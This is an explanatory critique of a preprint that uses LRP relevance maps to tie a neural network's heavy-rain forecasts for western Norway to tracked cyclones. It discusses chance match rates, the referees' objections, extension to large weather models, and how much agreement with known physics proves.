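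To explain the predictions, Guillaume-Castel and colleagues used the α1β0 rule in the convolutional layers and the ε rule in the fully connected ones. The ε rule lets some relevance become negative before it reaches the convolutional layers, so the final maps can contain negative areas despite the α1β0 rule. Integrated gradients gave similar large-scale patterns but noisier maps, so the researchers preferred LRP. The similar patterns are mildly reassuring about faithfulness, but the preference for clearer maps is based on how plausible they look.

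### Matching relevance to cyclones

The new part of the study is a procedure for linking each map to a particular cyclone. A separate program had already tracked the position and central pressure of cyclones in ERA5. For each of the 840 heavy-rain days and each of the seven lead times, the procedure works as follows:

1. Add up the relevance for the three input variables at each pixel, and scale the map so that its positive relevance sums to 100%.
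2. Find connected patches in which every pixel has more than 0.1% of the relevance. If the relevance were spread evenly, each pixel would have 0.006%.
3. Match a patch to a cyclone if any of its pixels lies within 500 km of the cyclone's centre. Divide patches that cover several cyclones, and combine those that belong to the same one.
4. Discard patches with less than 10% of the total relevance.
5. Assign the prediction to the cyclone with the strongest remaining patch, or to none if no patch is close enough to a cyclone.

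The share of maps matched to a cyclone fell with lead time:

| Days ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 93% | 86% | 72% | 54% | 37% | 30% | 34% |

A decline makes physical sense because many of the cyclones had not yet formed several days earlier. To check this, Guillaume-Castel and colleagues traced the cyclones matched on the day of the rain backwards in time. The number that already existed fell in a broadly similar way, but was somewhat lower than the number of matches at the longer leads. They suggest that the network may have used related cyclones that the tracking program counted as separate.

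The matched cyclones were also in sensible places. On the day of the rain, about 650 were in the European sector, mostly just off Norway, and about 150 were in the East Atlantic, near Iceland. At longer lead times they were further west, as expected for storms that travel east. Hardly any were in the Pacific, Asia or the tropics. The matched cyclones were unusually deep, with a median central pressure of 969 hPa, compared with 997 hPa for all tracked cyclones.

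Finally, the researchers rotated the map around each matched cyclone so that all the cyclones moved in the same direction, then averaged the relevance. The relevance of pressure peaked at the centre, where the pressure was lowest. The relevance of wind peaked about 500 km ahead and to the right of the centre, where the winds are often strongest.

### How many matches an uninformative map would get

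The 93% match rate needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. The domain contains 17 cyclones a day on average, including weak ones. Circles with a radius of 500 km around 17 centres would cover about 6% of the domain, ignoring overlap and map distortion, so a single randomly placed pixel would rarely match.

However, the procedure counts a whole patch as a match if even one of its pixels is inside a circle. A circular patch with a radius of 300 km would match whenever its centre was within 800 km of a cyclone, and about 15% of the domain is that close to one. If a map had three such patches in independent random places, the chance that at least one matched would be about 39%, which is higher than the observed rates four to six days ahead. Real patches are neither circular nor independent, so this isn't an estimate of the true chance rate, but it shows that the rates at long leads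 can't be interpreted without such an estimate.

Random placement can't explain the 93%, but a map that always showed the same bright patch off the Norwegian coast might. Heavy rain in western Norway usually occurs when a cyclone is nearby, and the study examined only days with heavy rain, so the patch would often match a cyclone even though it contained no information about the day's weather. A separate fixed map for each lead time, with the patch further west at longer leads, could also reproduce the westward shift of the matched cyclones.

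Two results are evidence against a completely fixed relevance map. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues show relevance following one cyclone over four days. Relevance averaged around the cyclones also has different shapes for pressure and wind, which a single fixed patch would not produce. But a slightly more complicated explanation could account for both results, in which each lead time has a fixed region of interest and relevance within it goes to the largest departures from average.

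This alternative is realistic because, at the first layer, the α1β0 propagation rule gives a large departure more relevance than a small one with the same weight. The largest pressure departures are often at the centres of deep cyclones, and the largest wind departures are in the belts of strong wind around them. Relevance could therefore peak in both places, and favour deep cyclones over weak ones, even if the convolutional filters were random.

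The 8 by 8 grid adds to the problem. If relevance converges in the α1β0 layers, as it did in other networks, the output has little influence on where relevance falls within a grid cell. Each cell is about 1,900 km wide, so the output layers might direct relevance to the sea off Norway while the input determines which 500 km circle it falls in. Nobody has measured convergence in this network, and four convolutional layers may be too few to produce it.

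Even under this alternative, the network would have learned something physically correct, because low pressure and strong winds off Norway do favour heavy rain there. But a weighted sum of the pressure and wind at each pixel could capture the same relationship, so the maps would not be evidence for the more interesting claim that the network recognises a cyclone as an object or follows it along its track.

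Three comparisons would help to separate these possibilities, and the preprint includes none of them:

- A fixed-map comparison would match the maps from one heavy-rain day with the cyclones from another in the same season. If 85% still matched, only 8 of the 93 percentage points would depend on the map following the day's weather.
- A random-weight comparison would repeat the procedure with an untrained network. Such a network would probably not favour the North Atlantic over the Pacific, so the sector results are the best evidence in the study that training shaped the maps. It might well reproduce the patterns around the cyclone centres.
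- A non-event comparison would examine days with a deep cyclone near Norway but no heavy rain. These days could show whether the network distinguishes the cyclones that bring heavy rain from those that don't.

To test whether the network follows the same cyclone over time, the study compares the number of matched cyclones at each lead time with the number that existed, and compares the regions they were in. But it doesn't report how often the cyclone matched two days before an event was the same one matched on the day itself, which would be easy to calculate from the tracking data.

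### Training years and the choice of inputs

The 840 events span 1979 to 2024. If they are evenly spread, about two thirds fall in the training years, and the network may have memorised features of individual days from those years. The preprint's main example, 14 August 2005, falls in the training years. Six days ahead, the network gave an 84% probability of heavy rain for that date, although its skill at that lead time was only 0.11 in the test years.

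That percentage is also easy to misread. Heavy rain is rare, so the researchers weighted heavy-rain days 19 times as much as other days in training. With this weighting, the best output for an event with true probability p is 19p / (19p + 1 - p). A day with the usual 5% chance of heavy rain should therefore get an output of 50%, and an output of 84% corresponds to a true chance of about 22%. The researchers also softened the labels of days just below the threshold, which would change these numbers somewhat. Reporting the match rates for the test years alone would remove the concern about memorisation.

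Guillaume-Castel and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of inputs made cyclones easier for the network to learn. Moisture also affects heavy rain in Norway, but the network had no moisture data. Cyclones are among the most prominent features in maps of pressure and wind, so few other features could receive relevance. A network that also received humidity would provide a stricter test, because a narrow band of moist air far from any cyclone's centre could then receive relevance. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues also accept that the method identifies a statistical match and can't establish a causal link.

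### The referees' objections

The journal published two anonymous reviews of the preprint in August 2026. The second referee questioned the decision to study only days when heavy rain occurred, whether or not the network had predicted it, and asked for separate results for correct warnings, false alarms, missed events and correctly predicted ordinary days. If relevance also falls on cyclones in false alarms, its presence there doesn't indicate that a prediction is right.

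The referee was also puzzled by the gap between the number of matches at longer leads and the number of cyclones that already existed. The network might be picking out unrelated cyclones by coincidence, the referee noted, which is a serious objection. The comparison of central pressures also needs a narrower reference group, because the current one includes cyclones in regions that could never affect Norway. The referee suggested restricting it to cyclones near western Norway.

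The referee also objected to the preprint's claim that earlier studies had not examined individual predictions. LRP always explains one prediction at a time, and most of the preprint's own results are averages or totals. The referee thought the real contribution was linking relevance maps to tracked weather systems. This seems right, and the procedure would be useful even if the Norwegian results proved weaker than they look.

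The first referee found the work interesting but had strong concerns about its framing. The referee thought that one region and a simple network weren't enough to validate a new method, and that several studies since 2020 had already made the general point that networks can learn sensible physics. The referee recommended either presenting the work as a study of Norwegian rainfall or adding a second case, preferably with a large weather model already in use.

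Guillaume-Castel posted replies to both reviews on 25 September 2026. The preprint was still under review, so its analysis and conclusions may change.

### Large weather models

The first referee named Microsoft's Aurora and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, two large networks that forecast global weather, as suitable models for a second case. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues had proposed applying their procedure to similar models, including Pangu-Weather and the European forecasting centre's AIFS. They expected to need a different explanation method, such as Grad-CAM or gradients, because LRP doesn't work with every architecture. The referee replied that extensions of LRP exist for almost any architecture and should cover most of these models with some engineering.

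Both positions have some support, since LRP rules for transformers exist but don't carry over reliably from one design to another. Anyone adapting LRP to Aurora would at least need to check how much relevance reaches the input.

Unlike a network with seven outputs, these models predict many variables at every point on the globe, so the user has to choose one number to explain, such as the rainfall over western Norway. They usually forecast a few hours ahead and then use the result as the input for the next step. With six-hour steps, a three-day forecast takes 12 passes through the network, and relevance has to be propagated back through all of them. A rule such as α1β0 can lose information within a single pass, so it could lose more over 12.

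The cyclone-matching procedure would transfer easily, because it needs only a map and a list of cyclone positions. It would also work with plain gradients, but the map would then show where a small change in today's weather would most affect the forecast. A place can be sensitive without containing a cyclone, for instance if one is about to form there, so a low match rate wouldn't be evidence against the model.

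### Agreement with known physics as evidence

Agreement with known physics can rule out some serious faults. If most of the relevance for Norwegian rain had been over the Pacific, the researchers would have had good reason to suspect the network or the map, but they checked for this and didn't find it. The check is most useful when it could easily have failed, as with Toms and colleagues' comparison of eastern and central El Niño events.

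A match between a relevance map and a known weather pattern is much weaker evidence that the map is faithful when other explanations predict the same match. Suppose a faithful map matches a cyclone on 93% of heavy-rain days. If an uninformative map would match on 30% of them, a match is about three times as likely with the faithful map. If the uninformative map would match on 85%, a match is only 1.1 times as likely with the faithful map, and so is little evidence of faithfulness. For Norway, nobody knows whether 30% or 85% is closer to the true rate, so the study gives stronger support to the claim that the network uses the right part of the Atlantic than to the claim that it recognises cyclones.

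A map that disagrees with known physics is also ambiguous, because the map may be unfaithful, the network may have learned a shortcut, or the physical knowledge may be incomplete. A researcher who always assumed the map was unfaithful would miss shortcuts, such as the horse classifier's copyright tag, and new discoveries in climate science.

This is a problem for the proposal by Toms and colleagues to treat the interpretation of a network as a scientific result in itself. They tested the methods on El Niño first so that scientists could trust them on unfamiliar patterns. But success with a small network and a strong, well-known signal is limited evidence that the methods will work with a deeper network, another propagation rule or a weaker signal.

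An unfamiliar pattern therefore needs two further tests. For example, a map might suggest that warm water in part of the North Pacific leads to a warm spring in Canada. To test the map, one can add that warm water to the network's input and see whether its forecast changes. To test the claim about the climate, one can add the warm water to a physical climate model and see whether Canada becomes warmer. The second test can fail even if the map describes the network perfectly.
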